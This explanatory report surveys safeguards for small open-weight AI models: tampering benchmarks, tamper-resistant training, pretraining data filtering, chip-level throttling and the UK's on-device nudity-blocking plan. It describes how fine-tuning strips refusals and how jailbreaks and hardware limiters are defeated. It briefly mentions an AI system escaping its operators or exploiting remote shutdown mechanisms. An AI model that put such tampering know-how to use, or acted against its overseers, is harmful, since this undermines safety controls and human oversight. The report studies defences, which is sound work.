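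Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk explains, however, that Anthropic could try only the 64% approach on Claude, because the other two need more control than Anthropic gives its customers. The failure of that approach suggests that Claude's safeguards are stronger than GLM-5.3's. The other two results show the advantage of keeping the weights private, and Claude would probably do much worse on them if its weights were public. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it competes with Z.ai and publishes no weights.

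Refusals are no stronger in small models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It tested 21 open-weight models, nearly all of which would fit on a gaming card or even a phone. The study scored each model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing replies. It then tampered with each model using nine methods, with up to 40 settings for each, and kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

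The limit on lost ability matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. Without it, one version of Qwen3-8B looked very harmful, but its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%, so it would have been little use to anyone. Even with the limit, all 21 models reached harmfulness scores above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials, a 32-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model were about as easy to tamper with, so size seems to make little difference.

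Refusal training is still worth having because most people use a model unmodified, and an ordinary user who asks for something harmful on impulse will usually get a refusal. It does little against a person who is willing to look for an altered copy. Some developers also train their models to refuse much less thoroughly than others do. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 for harmfulness before anyone had tampered with it.

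### Rehearsing attacks during training

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. The best-known method is tamper-resistant training (TAR), by Tamirisa and colleagues, in which the developer attacks the model repeatedly while training it. Its objective is to find the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of L_safe(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_ability(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average runs over many such attacks. L_safe is a loss, a number that is high when the attacked model behaves harmfully. L_ability is high when the unattacked model does badly on ordinary tasks. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂ to set how much each part counts.

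During TAR training, a program makes a temporary copy of the model and trains the copy to be harmful for a number of steps. It measures how harmful the copy has become, works out which changes to the original would have made this attack less effective, and applies them. It then discards the copy and repeats the process with another attack. Normal refusal training only adjusts how the model behaves now, whereas TAR also adjusts how it would behave after an attack.

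Simulating attacks takes a lot of computing power because each small improvement to the original model requires a new simulated attack. Developers therefore keep the simulations short. A real attacker can train the model for longer, or in a way the developer never simulated.

Self-destructing models, which Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2023, take a different approach. They allow the attacker to retrain the model but try to make the result useless. A later method called SEAM does this by minimising

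L_unlearn(θ) + α × L_keep(θ) + β × cos(g_harm, g_ordinary)

The first term makes harmful replies less likely, the second preserves the model's useful behaviour, and the third makes the model self-destruct. Each g is a gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss on a set of examples fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way to reduce the loss. The cosine measures how closely the directions for harmful and ordinary examples agree. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

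Suppose an attacker takes one small training step of size η on harmful examples. The effect on ordinary tasks is approximately

change in ordinary loss ≈ −η × |g_harm| × |g_ordinary| × cos(g_harm, g_ordinary)

If the cosine is negative, the ordinary loss goes up. SEAM pushes the cosine towards −1, so each step towards harmful behaviour should also damage the model's general ability. The model still mostly refuses after an attacker trains it lightly, but it barely works after heavy training.

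The formula holds only for small steps near the weights the developer published. Further away, the two directions may no longer oppose each other. The attacker also loses little when an attempt fails, because they can start again from the original file with other settings. Self-destruction could also hurt legitimate users. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on toxicology records might damage it because the records resemble the examples SEAM treats as harmful.

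### How well the defences hold up

Developers of these defences often report much better results than outsiders can reproduce. Hossain and colleagues note that papers proposing a defence commonly claim it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best defence in independent tests lasts several hundred. The papers also use different attacks and measures of harm, so their claims are hard to compare.

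*TamperBench* applied the same tests to 21 models, including five versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the inventors of various defences had published themselves. The table compares two of these with the ordinary model. CRL is a defence that tries to disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful requests.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmfulness after the worst attack | MMLU-Pro score before any attack |
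|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 0.45 |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | about 0.18 |

TAR reduced the harm more than any of the other defences, but it also cut the model's score on a test of ordinary ability by more than half. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and about 8 percentage points came from answers in the wrong format. Few people would choose such a model over the undefended one, which they can still download.

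Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters. Two of the defences cut MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models from around 0.4 to below 0.1, about the score expected from guessing on a test with up to ten options per question. The attacked models still produced harmful answers. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The seven defences included Self-Degraded Defense, which is related to SEAM, but not SEAM itself. On the two models for which the paper reports the comparison, average harmfulness with Self-Degraded Defense stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's.

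The defences did better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with very little harmful data. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. These defences may be useful to a firm that wants to fine-tune a model without accidentally weakening its refusals. Both Booster and a version of TAR left harmfulness at 0.82 or more against the full attack, whatever their settings.

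The best recent result comes from PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*. It deals with the cost of rehearsals by using each one many times. The training program simulates an attack of 300 steps and records δ, the total change that the attack made to the weights. For the next 1,000 steps it adjusts the model to minimise

α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

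L is the loss on safe replies to harmful requests, so the first part is low if the model still replies safely after the recorded attack, and the second is low if it replies safely without an attack. In the main experiments α was 0.5, which weights the two parts equally. The program then simulates a new attack on the improved model, and goes through the cycle 15 times.

A mathematical argument in the paper supports the longer rehearsals. The developer wants to improve the model as it will be after the real attack, but can only measure it after the rehearsed one. This can cause an error in the direction of each adjustment to the model. The argument puts a bound on that error, which shrinks as the rehearsal gets closer in length to the real attack. But part of the bound grows with the length of the real attack even when the two lengths match, so the argument gives less assurance against longer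 attacks.

The researchers tested PATCHER mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone. They fine-tuned each version on a mixture of harmful examples and school mathematics, then counted how often it gave a fully harmful reply to requests from a standard set. The rows of the table differ by the source of the attacker's harmful examples.

| Attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
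|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in the rehearsals | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| A second collection | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| A third collection | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

PATCHER cut the attacker's success rate by two-thirds when the attack used familiar data, but by very little when it used the third collection. This is a serious weakness, because the developer has to guess which data an attacker will choose. The protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training here, although it had helped slightly in *TamperBench*. Its performance therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and how the researchers apply it.

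PATCHER appears to reduce ordinary ability much less than TAR does. After fine-tuning, the defended model did about as well at school mathematics as the one with ordinary safety training. That is a narrow test, and the paper's main results include no broad measure like MMLU-Pro. Setting α to 1, which counts only the model's behaviour after an attack, sometimes made the model produce incoherent text. PATCHER took 2.25 hours to train, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training and 2.5 for TAR. Running the attack and the defence at the same time on separate chips reduced PATCHER's time to 1.55 hours.

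PATCHER also made the model harder to jailbreak. It cut the success rate of one kind of jailbreak prompt from 53.5% to 15.0%, and of another from 95.5% to 53.5%. This could help even if determined attackers can still retrain the model, because far more people can type a prompt than fine-tune a model.

All these methods are meant mainly to make the model resist retraining. Kuo, Smith and Yadav found in May 2026 that such defences also fail against simpler changes to a model.

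### Leaving dangerous material out of training

An attacker can't recover knowledge that a model never had, and would have to teach it from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, or about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP of compute, which is far below any legal threshold.

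A training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter has to use little computing power on each one. It first looks for terms on a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 specialised biology papers. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier, a program trained to recognise the dangerous topics, can then check the content of the rest. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

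O'Brien and colleagues used two versions of this filter. The stronger version deleted every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The weaker version did the same in the main phase, but in a short final phase it used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged. Both versions were designed to remove too much, and they presumably removed some ordinary biology along with the dangerous material.

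The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and bioweapons. The questions are harmless stand-ins for knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They lost no measurable ability outside biology.

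The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with any other defence, and the researchers estimated a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid a defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

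Ten thousand steps is still a small amount of training. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $70 at the rental price implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. Anyone able to do that could afford to continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues concede this, but argue that good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they contain only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Someone who wanted to teach a model real weapons knowledge would first need people who had it. It is unknown how much of this material an attacker would need.

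### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and tested the models with and without the summary in the prompt. With the summary, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones. A small model connected to a search engine could fill some gaps in its knowledge this way.

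It is hard to tell how dangerous this gap is. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can read it without a model. They also designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary, so the test mainly measured reading. It did not measure whether a filtered model could help a beginner understand a long technical paper that they couldn't follow alone, which would be much more worrying.

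Circuit breaking partly closes the gap. Models with this defence did badly on the questions even when given the answers, and filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with the summaries.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the models on false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the specialised papers with errors and mixed these into the last phase of training. This did not work better than filtering and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics. The researchers suspect that the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

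These results come from one study. Its models had not been trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size, and its test covered facts rather than the ability to plan or carry out an attack. The models were small, however, so the findings apply directly to the kind of model that people run at home. Several large developers say they also filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how well the filter had worked.

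### Which harms omission can prevent

Leaving knowledge out of the training data works best when the knowledge is precise, rare and hard to replace. For example, the details of how a virus becomes more infectious appear in a small share of documents, which a filter can find and remove without much effect on what else the model learns. A model cannot easily work out such details from general knowledge.

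Hacking is a harder case because a model probably needs mostly the same knowledge to find flaws in software as it does to write and repair it. A developer who removed everything useful for hacking from a small programming model would also remove most of the programming ability that customers pay for.

Leaving material out of the training data can do almost nothing to prevent persuasive or fraudulent writing. Writing a phishing e-mail takes the same skills as writing a normal business letter, and only the sender's purpose makes it a fraud. Even if a developer removed every scam, the model would still learn how to sound like a bank or a manager from millions of honest letters. The persuasion experiments gave no sign that a small model needs special knowledge to write an effective message.

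Filtering out harmful text can backfire when the aim is to change a model's behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful material from training data and then gave the models refusal training. The filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. Those researchers suggest that a model may need examples of harmful behaviour to learn to recognise and avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to general tendencies, such as being abusive or willing to help with a crime, but not to precise scientific facts. They present this as a hypothesis, and it fits all the results so far.

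Filtering training data also works better when the missing material is hard to replace. People can fine-tune the video model Wan to restore the sexual content that its developer filtered out, because sexual images are easy to collect. Few people could collect reliable instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous.

Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can make future small models safer but not the ones people have already downloaded. If one developer filters its biology data and another publishes an equally capable model without doing so, anyone who wants the missing knowledge will use the second model. Filtering would help most if the main developers of small models all adopted it before any of those models became good enough at biology to be dangerous. It takes under 1% of training compute, so developers have little reason to refuse because of cost.

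## Limits built into consumer chips

A limit built into a chip would apply to every model its owner runs on it, including uncensored derivatives and models whose developers never filtered their training data. The maker could cap the chip's speed, make it slow down when it detects a certain kind of work, or restrict it to models with an approved signature. The chip could also produce a signed proof, called an attestation, of what it is running. Consumer chips do very little of this.

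| Limit | Consumer chips | Data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | Nvidia has limited the AI performance of some cards | Proposed: 1% of normal speed once a licence expires |
| Slowing recognised work | Nvidia's mining limiter, 2021–2022 | Simulated for language models |
| Signed models only | None | Proposed for large training runs, no prototype |
| Attestation | No trustworthy record of use | Available on Nvidia's H100 |

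Nvidia already caps the AI performance of its consumer chips for commercial reasons. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the think tank IAPS, explains that chip makers want companies to buy data-centre chips, which cost over ten times as much as high-end consumer cards.

Caps meant for safety exist only as proposals, and the proposals are for data-centre chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. In one, a chip needs a licence that must be renewed regularly, and it drops to 1% of its performance when the licence runs out. Ansari rates this as needing further research.

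Attestation already works on the H100, a data-centre chip. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware (its built-in software) carries a valid signature. It can then sign a report on its own state for a secure area of the computer's main processor to verify. A cloud customer can withhold confidential data until the report has been verified. But a person who runs a model offline at home doesn't have to prove anything to anyone, so attestation alone would not restrain them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) states that current commercial graphics chips have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use.

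In a signed-model scheme, an approved body would calculate a model file's hash and sign it with a secret key. The chip would recalculate the hash before loading the file and refuse to run it if the signature did not match. Anyone who fine-tuned or quantized a model, even for a legitimate purpose, would need a new signature. A more basic problem is that a graphics chip receives only a program and numbers to multiply. Any program can supply those numbers, so the chip could keep out unsigned models only by refusing all unsigned programs, as games consoles do. Sastry and colleagues describe a version in which a chip starts a large training run only after several parties have signed it, an idea Ansari calls speculative.

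### Nvidia's mining limiter

The best test of such limits on consumer hardware is Nvidia's attempt to discourage cryptocurrency mining. Miners earned the currency Ethereum by having graphics cards repeat one calculation millions of times a second, and by early 2021 they were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to get them. That February, Nvidia announced a limiter for the new RTX 3060 in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. The card's driver, the software that controls it, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Notebookcheck, a hardware review site, reported 25 million calculations a second with the limiter and 45 to 50 million without it.

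The limiter worked for less than a month. In March, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lacked part of the limiting code. The card accepted only drivers signed by Nvidia, but Nvidia had signed this one, as Smith explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021). Nvidia took the driver down, but people had already copied it, and it had no expiry date.

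Nvidia then changed the cards themselves. RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May would work only with a newer driver, according to Smith's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021), but cards already sold still worked with the faulty one. Miners soon found ways around the new version too. One program recovered 70% of full speed, and in May 2022 another recovered all of it on the more expensive RTX 3080 Ti, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported. Some owners of other cards saw no improvement.

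Nvidia removed the limiter in October 2022. By then, a crash in cryptocurrency prices and a change in how Ethereum worked had ended miners' demand for cards. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) credits those two events, not the limiter, with bringing card prices down.

The limiter did slow some miners for about a year, and it spared gamers because games do not run Ethereum's calculation. It also had an economic advantage that an AI limiter would lack. By Smith's estimate, an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned around $5 a day, so halving its speed removed at least half of a miner's incentive to buy it. A fraudster's income, however, depends on how many victims pay, so writing messages more slowly may not reduce it at all.

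### Why AI is harder to recognise

Nvidia knew what to look for because every Ethereum miner had to run the same published calculation, but the limiter ignored currencies that used different ones (ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*). Language models are much harder to single out because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, as does a lot of ordinary software. When Nvidia announced the limiter, it also advertised DLSS, which uses AI to sharpen the picture in games. Video-call programs blur backgrounds with neural networks, and NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024) describes how companies are building AI into the operating systems of computers and phones.

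Ansari cites programs that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and memory traffic. But that figure comes from cooperative cloud environments, and nobody has systematically tested what happens when users disguise their work. The programs also looked for training, whereas a fraudster only needs to run a finished model.

A chip might be able to limit language models without recognising them, by restricting something they depend on more than other programs do. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated this on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. Adding a delay to one of the chip's internal memories slowed text generation by up to 80%. Their throttles slowed most of the six other workloads they tested, from scientific computing, format conversion and graphics, far less.

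These results are promising for telling language models apart from other programs, but a fraudster and a student may run the same model, and the chip does the same arithmetic for both. Ma and Forzani rely on a separate detector or an outside authority to decide when to turn on the throttle. They are mainly concerned with an AI system that escapes its operator's control in a data centre, where someone is more likely to be watching.

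### How strict a cap would have to be

A cap on all AI work would avoid the problem of recognising harmful use. Rereading the weights for each token limits how fast a chip can write a single reply:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ model size

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read each second. A card with about the bandwidth of an RTX 5090, 1,800 GB a second, can generate at most 1,800 ÷ 15 = 120 tokens a second if it has to read all of a 30-billion-parameter model, quantized to 15 GB, for each token. The table shows how different caps would affect a disinformation campaign of 100,000 posts of 50 tokens each and two ordinary tasks.

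| Speed left | Tokens per second | 100,000 posts | 300-token letter | 8,000-token reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 12 hours | 3 seconds | 1 minute |
| 50% | 60 | 23 hours | 5 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 20% | 24 | 2.4 days | 13 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 3% | 3.6 | 16 days | 83 seconds | 37 minutes |
| 1% | 1.2 | 48 days | 4 minutes | nearly 2 hours |

A cap that halved the card's speed, as the mining limiter did, would still let it finish in under a day, well within the 15 to 30 days that Puri allowed. Even the 80% cut that Ma and Forzani simulated would leave plenty of time. The cap would have to cut the card's speed by about 97% to push the campaign past 15 days, and many people would then find the card useless for running a language model.

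A botnet operator could also get around a cap on memory bandwidth more easily than an ordinary user, because a card can read the weights once and use them to write many posts at the same time. Writing 16 posts at once could raise the output at the 3% level to almost 60 tokens a second, enough to finish in about a day. Someone chatting with a model usually needs only one reply at a time, so they wouldn't benefit.

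The operator could also switch to a smaller model. Ma and Forzani count this as a success for their throttle, since a weaker model should be less dangerous. That may be true for hacking, but it is hardly true for short persuasive messages, which small models already write about as well as large ones. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4.3 GB at 4 bits, so a card limited to half its usual bandwidth could still generate about 200 tokens a second with it.

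A moderate cap would be more of a nuisance to someone using a model for hacking, because a single attempt can take many tokens. CAISI's settings allowed roughly a million for each hacking puzzle. If the model had to write them all in sequence, halving the card's speed would add over two hours to each attempt. That would slow an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts, though they could buy a second card to make up for it.

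### Old chips, foreign chips and owners with tools

Any limit would take years to reach most computers. Nvidia exempted cards it had already sold from its mining limiter, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. On-chip metering would count the operations a chip performs. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to spread widely. The total is five and a half to eight years, whereas a new AI capability probably reaches consumer hardware in about one.

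A rule on new cards would involve few companies, because a handful of American firms dominate the consumer market. But IAPS thinks Chinese-made AI chips will probably perform about as well as high-end consumer cards, so buyers who wanted an unrestricted chip could buy one of those instead. Small models also run on laptop processors and phone chips, so a rule covering only graphics cards would miss many of the devices people use.

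Owners can also tamper with a chip in private for as long as they like. In 2025, researchers with physical access to computers defeated the protections of several processors designed to hide data from the computers' owners. Ansari argues that governments should aim for chips that reveal tampering, much as nuclear inspectors try to detect cheating, and should not expect to make tampering impossible. This could work in a data centre that inspectors visit, but regular inspections of private homes would be unacceptable in most countries.

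### Privacy and security costs

A chip that reported its work to a regulator could reveal details of its owner's health, finances, politics and private messages. A speed cap would avoid this problem but would slow everyone. Slowing only harmful work would require the device to scan the content of what its owner writes.

Sastry and colleagues warn that attackers, or even an AI system acting against its operators, could exploit a mechanism for switching chips off remotely. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ threatened to publish a way around Nvidia's mining limiter unless the company met its demands. Other criminals hid malware in programs that supposedly removed the limiter (PC Gamer). People who wanted to unlock an AI limit could fall for the same kind of trick.

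### Who wants limits on consumer chips

Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving consumer hardware out, even though they are among the leading advocates of governing AI through computing power. A later paper, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), similarly proposes limiting the size of training clusters (groups of connected chips) without disrupting smaller-scale training or everyday use of models.

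Export policy has posed the main challenge to this line. The Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips. As introduced, it covered classes that include the RTX 4090, according to PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high end GPUs*. Its supporters say they always meant it for data-centre chips (CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). In November 2026, it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. The US semiconductor industry's trade association had called the Chip Security Act's tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia staff privately told a congressman that the company could implement them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

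Even if the bill covered gaming cards, it would only help the government find out whether a card had reached a prohibited country. It would not reveal what the card was running or slow the card down. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page supporting the bill, quotes a clause saying the law does not require kill switches or other mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions.

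IAPS goes further than Sastry and colleagues by recommending tighter export rules for future consumer cards that suit large AI workloads. It worries about Chinese organisations linking thousands of cards together, and its proposals would not affect someone with one card at home. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out consumer hardware has a drawback, because more and more risky capabilities will run on computers that regulators cannot control. They recommend using the large computers that regulators can control to develop defences before that happens.

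## Content checks built into phones and operating systems

Unlike a chip, a phone's operating system handles the finished photo, video or message before it reaches the screen, so it can separate harmful content from harmless. A phone maker can therefore install an on-device classifier, a small program that scores this content without sending it off the phone.

To check a photo, the program shrinks it to a standard size and passes the pixels through a neural network trained on labelled examples, which outputs a score between 0 and 1 for a category such as nudity. If the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the phone maker, the system shows a warning, blurs the picture, blocks it, or reports it. A lower threshold catches more nudity but also flags more innocent photos of beaches and babies. A text classifier scores words in the same way.

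Apple's and Google's checks mostly cover their own apps. As TechRadar's *A spy in your pocket* (2026) explains, Apple's Communication Safety feature is on by default for users under 18 and blurs explicit images that arrive through iMessage, AirDrop, FaceTime video messages or shared albums. Google's Messages app has a similar warning. Neither covers Snapchat or Instagram, which teenagers use more. Apple also offers other developers a nudity check they can add to their apps.

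HarmBlock, made by the British company SafeToNet, checks pictures when the phone displays, stores or broadcasts them, regardless of which app or AI model produced them. The phone maker HMD built it into the Fuse, a smartphone for children, where it also deletes stored nude images. TechRadar's *'It could change lives'* reports that when HarmBlock detects nudity, it blocks the entire screen and closes any communication app, which ends a video call.

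Guardrails on a phone maker's own AI model cover much less. Apple lets app developers use the small language model that comes with its recent phones, and Apple's software checks the prompts and replies. An app that includes its own open-weight model avoids those guardrails.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the content it is meant to find is rare. Suppose a system checks 100 million images a day, of which one in 10,000 is prohibited. It detects 95% of the prohibited images and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

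correct flags = 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

wrong flags = 99,990,000 × 0.01 = 999,900

More than 99% of the flags are wrong. Finding every prohibited image would barely help, because it would add only 500 correct flags. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

The harm from wrong flags depends on what happens next. If the device only blurs a photo, and its owner can still open it, a mistake is just a nuisance. But a million wrong reports a day would swamp the police and expose many innocent people to suspicion.

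SafeToNet's co-founder, Sharon Pursey, told TechRadar that HarmBlock is more than 98% accurate. The vendor's own figure doesn't separate missed nudity from false alarms. If the program checked the screen once a second for three hours and 2% of those checks were false alarms, there would be 216 of them. They would come in clusters, since the screen often changes little from one second to the next, but a phone that went blank even a tenth as often would be hard to use. Accuracy on test pictures is therefore a poor guide to how well such a check works in daily life.

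### Apple's 2021 plan to report known images

Apple tried to solve the false-alarm problem in August 2021, when it announced a system for finding child-abuse images in photos uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The system would have compared each photo with a list of abuse images that child-protection organisations had already identified, rather than judging whether the photo showed nudity.

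The iPhone would calculate a perceptual hash of each photo with a program called NeuralHash. Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash is meant to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. The phone would attach an encrypted record of the comparison to each upload. Apple could open these records only after an account reached about 30 matches. An employee would then look at reduced copies of the matching photos and report any real abuse images to a US child-protection centre.

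Requiring 30 matches makes accidental accusations extremely unlikely. If one innocent photo in a million matches the list by chance, a person with 10,000 photos has about a 1% chance of a single false match and practically no chance of 30. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

That reasoning works only if false matches happen by chance. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and published it. A researcher soon made a meaningless grey picture with the same hash as a photo of a dog. This suggested that someone could send a victim harmless-looking pictures designed to match the list. Another researcher found two pairs of different pictures with matching hashes in ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million images. Apple replied that the published version was not the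 final one, and that a second, secret hash on its servers would catch false matches before an employee saw them.

The system could search for any image on its list, so civil liberties groups had a broader fear that governments would make Apple add political material. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but it postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. iDrop News' *UK Could Jail Tech Bosses If Devices Fail to Block Nudity* attributes the decision to the groups' criticism. Apple kept the separate nudity warning in Messages, but removed a feature that would have alerted parents of children under 13, because abusive parents might have retaliated.

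### The UK's plan to block nude images

The UK government wants phones to block nude images for children without reporting anyone. It set out this aim in December 2025, in a plan to reduce violence against women and girls. At that stage it intended only to persuade Apple and Google, according to *UK to “encourage” Apple and Google to put nudity-blocking systems on phones*.

On 8 June 2026, Prime Minister Keir Starmer gave Apple and Google three months to act on nude images on children's devices. The UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* covers new and existing smartphones and tablets. If the companies do nothing, the government threatens legislation and fines, with criminal liability for executives as a last resort. Adults could turn the block off by proving their age. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 9th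 June 2026* (2026), one member asked whether children would simply stay on old operating systems. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that a parent handing down an old phone would only need to reset it.

Apple had already introduced age checks for UK iPhone users and turned on its safety features for anyone it had not verified as an adult. But its nudity detection did not cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging apps, so children could still take and send nude photos.

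Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, reported on the talks on 8 September. Apple and Google had offered to change their operating systems to make it harder for children to share nude images, and had made progress on blocking pictures instead of blurring them. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, she called this "a step in the right direction" but said it was not enough, and promised a law. The government will reconsider whether it needs the law if companies introduce adequate protections first. It also plans to require that apps used by children prevent them from viewing or sharing nudity.

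The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) gives three principles for the bill. Phones must block nude images in every feature, including the camera and other companies' apps. The block must be on by default, and only an adult who passes a robust age check may remove it. *UK law for device-level child protections now in the works* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that officials had orders to start drafting, but that Nandy gave no timetable. Neither iOS nor Android then blocked the taking and sending of nude images across the whole device, according to *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026).

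The planned law differs from Apple's abandoned system in its target and its consequences.

| Check | Target | Where it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Communication Safety | Nudity | Apple's own messaging and sharing features | Blurs the image |
| HarmBlock on the HMD Fuse | Nudity | Screen, camera and stored files | Blocks the screen and deletes files |
| Apple's 2021 plan | Known child-abuse images | Photos on their way to iCloud | Human review after about 30 matches, then a report |
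| Planned UK law | Nudity | The whole device | Blocks the image unless an adult has proved their age |

### Privacy objections and the government's reply

Shabana Mahmood (2026), then home secretary, answered the privacy objections by promising "no data collection, no monitoring and no reporting". If the law includes those protections, a false alarm can't lead to a police investigation, and information about what was blocked never leaves the phone. This would remove one of the most serious risks of Apple's 2021 plan.

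The promise is harder to reconcile with the age check. ITIF's *UK's Latest Online Safety Proposal Would Further Erode Privacy and Free Speech* (2026) objects that adults would have to give up some anonymity to use their own devices without restrictions. Companies that check age can also fail to protect the data they collect. TechRadar cites a leak from an outside supplier that exposed identity photos of 70,000 users of the chat service Discord. Cowburn's *Nudity scanning tech will leave us more exposed* (2026) argues for an opt-in system that parents could turn on for their children. This would spare other adults the age check, but it would miss children whose parents never set it up, which is why the government wants the block on by default.

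Critics also fear that a government could later extend the check to other material. They call such systems client-side scanning, which Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025) defines as scanning messages on a user's device before they are sent and comparing them with a database of offending content. The nudity block needs no such database, but it would give the operating system a way to stop a private message based on its content. A software update could then change what it stops. When Lord Young of Acton raised this in the Lords, Baroness Lloyd replied that the measure concerned only nudity detection on children's phones.

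There is already some pressure to go further. In IWF's *Collective recommendations for tackling online CSEA* (2026), child-protection groups suggest that the government consider mandatory detection of child-abuse images on all devices, including adults' devices. This is far from political censorship, but it would apply checks meant to protect children to everyone. The Online Safety Act already lets the regulator, Ofcom, order services to use accredited technology to find abuse and terrorism content. Index on Censorship expects this technology to be some form of client-side scanning. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) concludes that governments should reject this approach.

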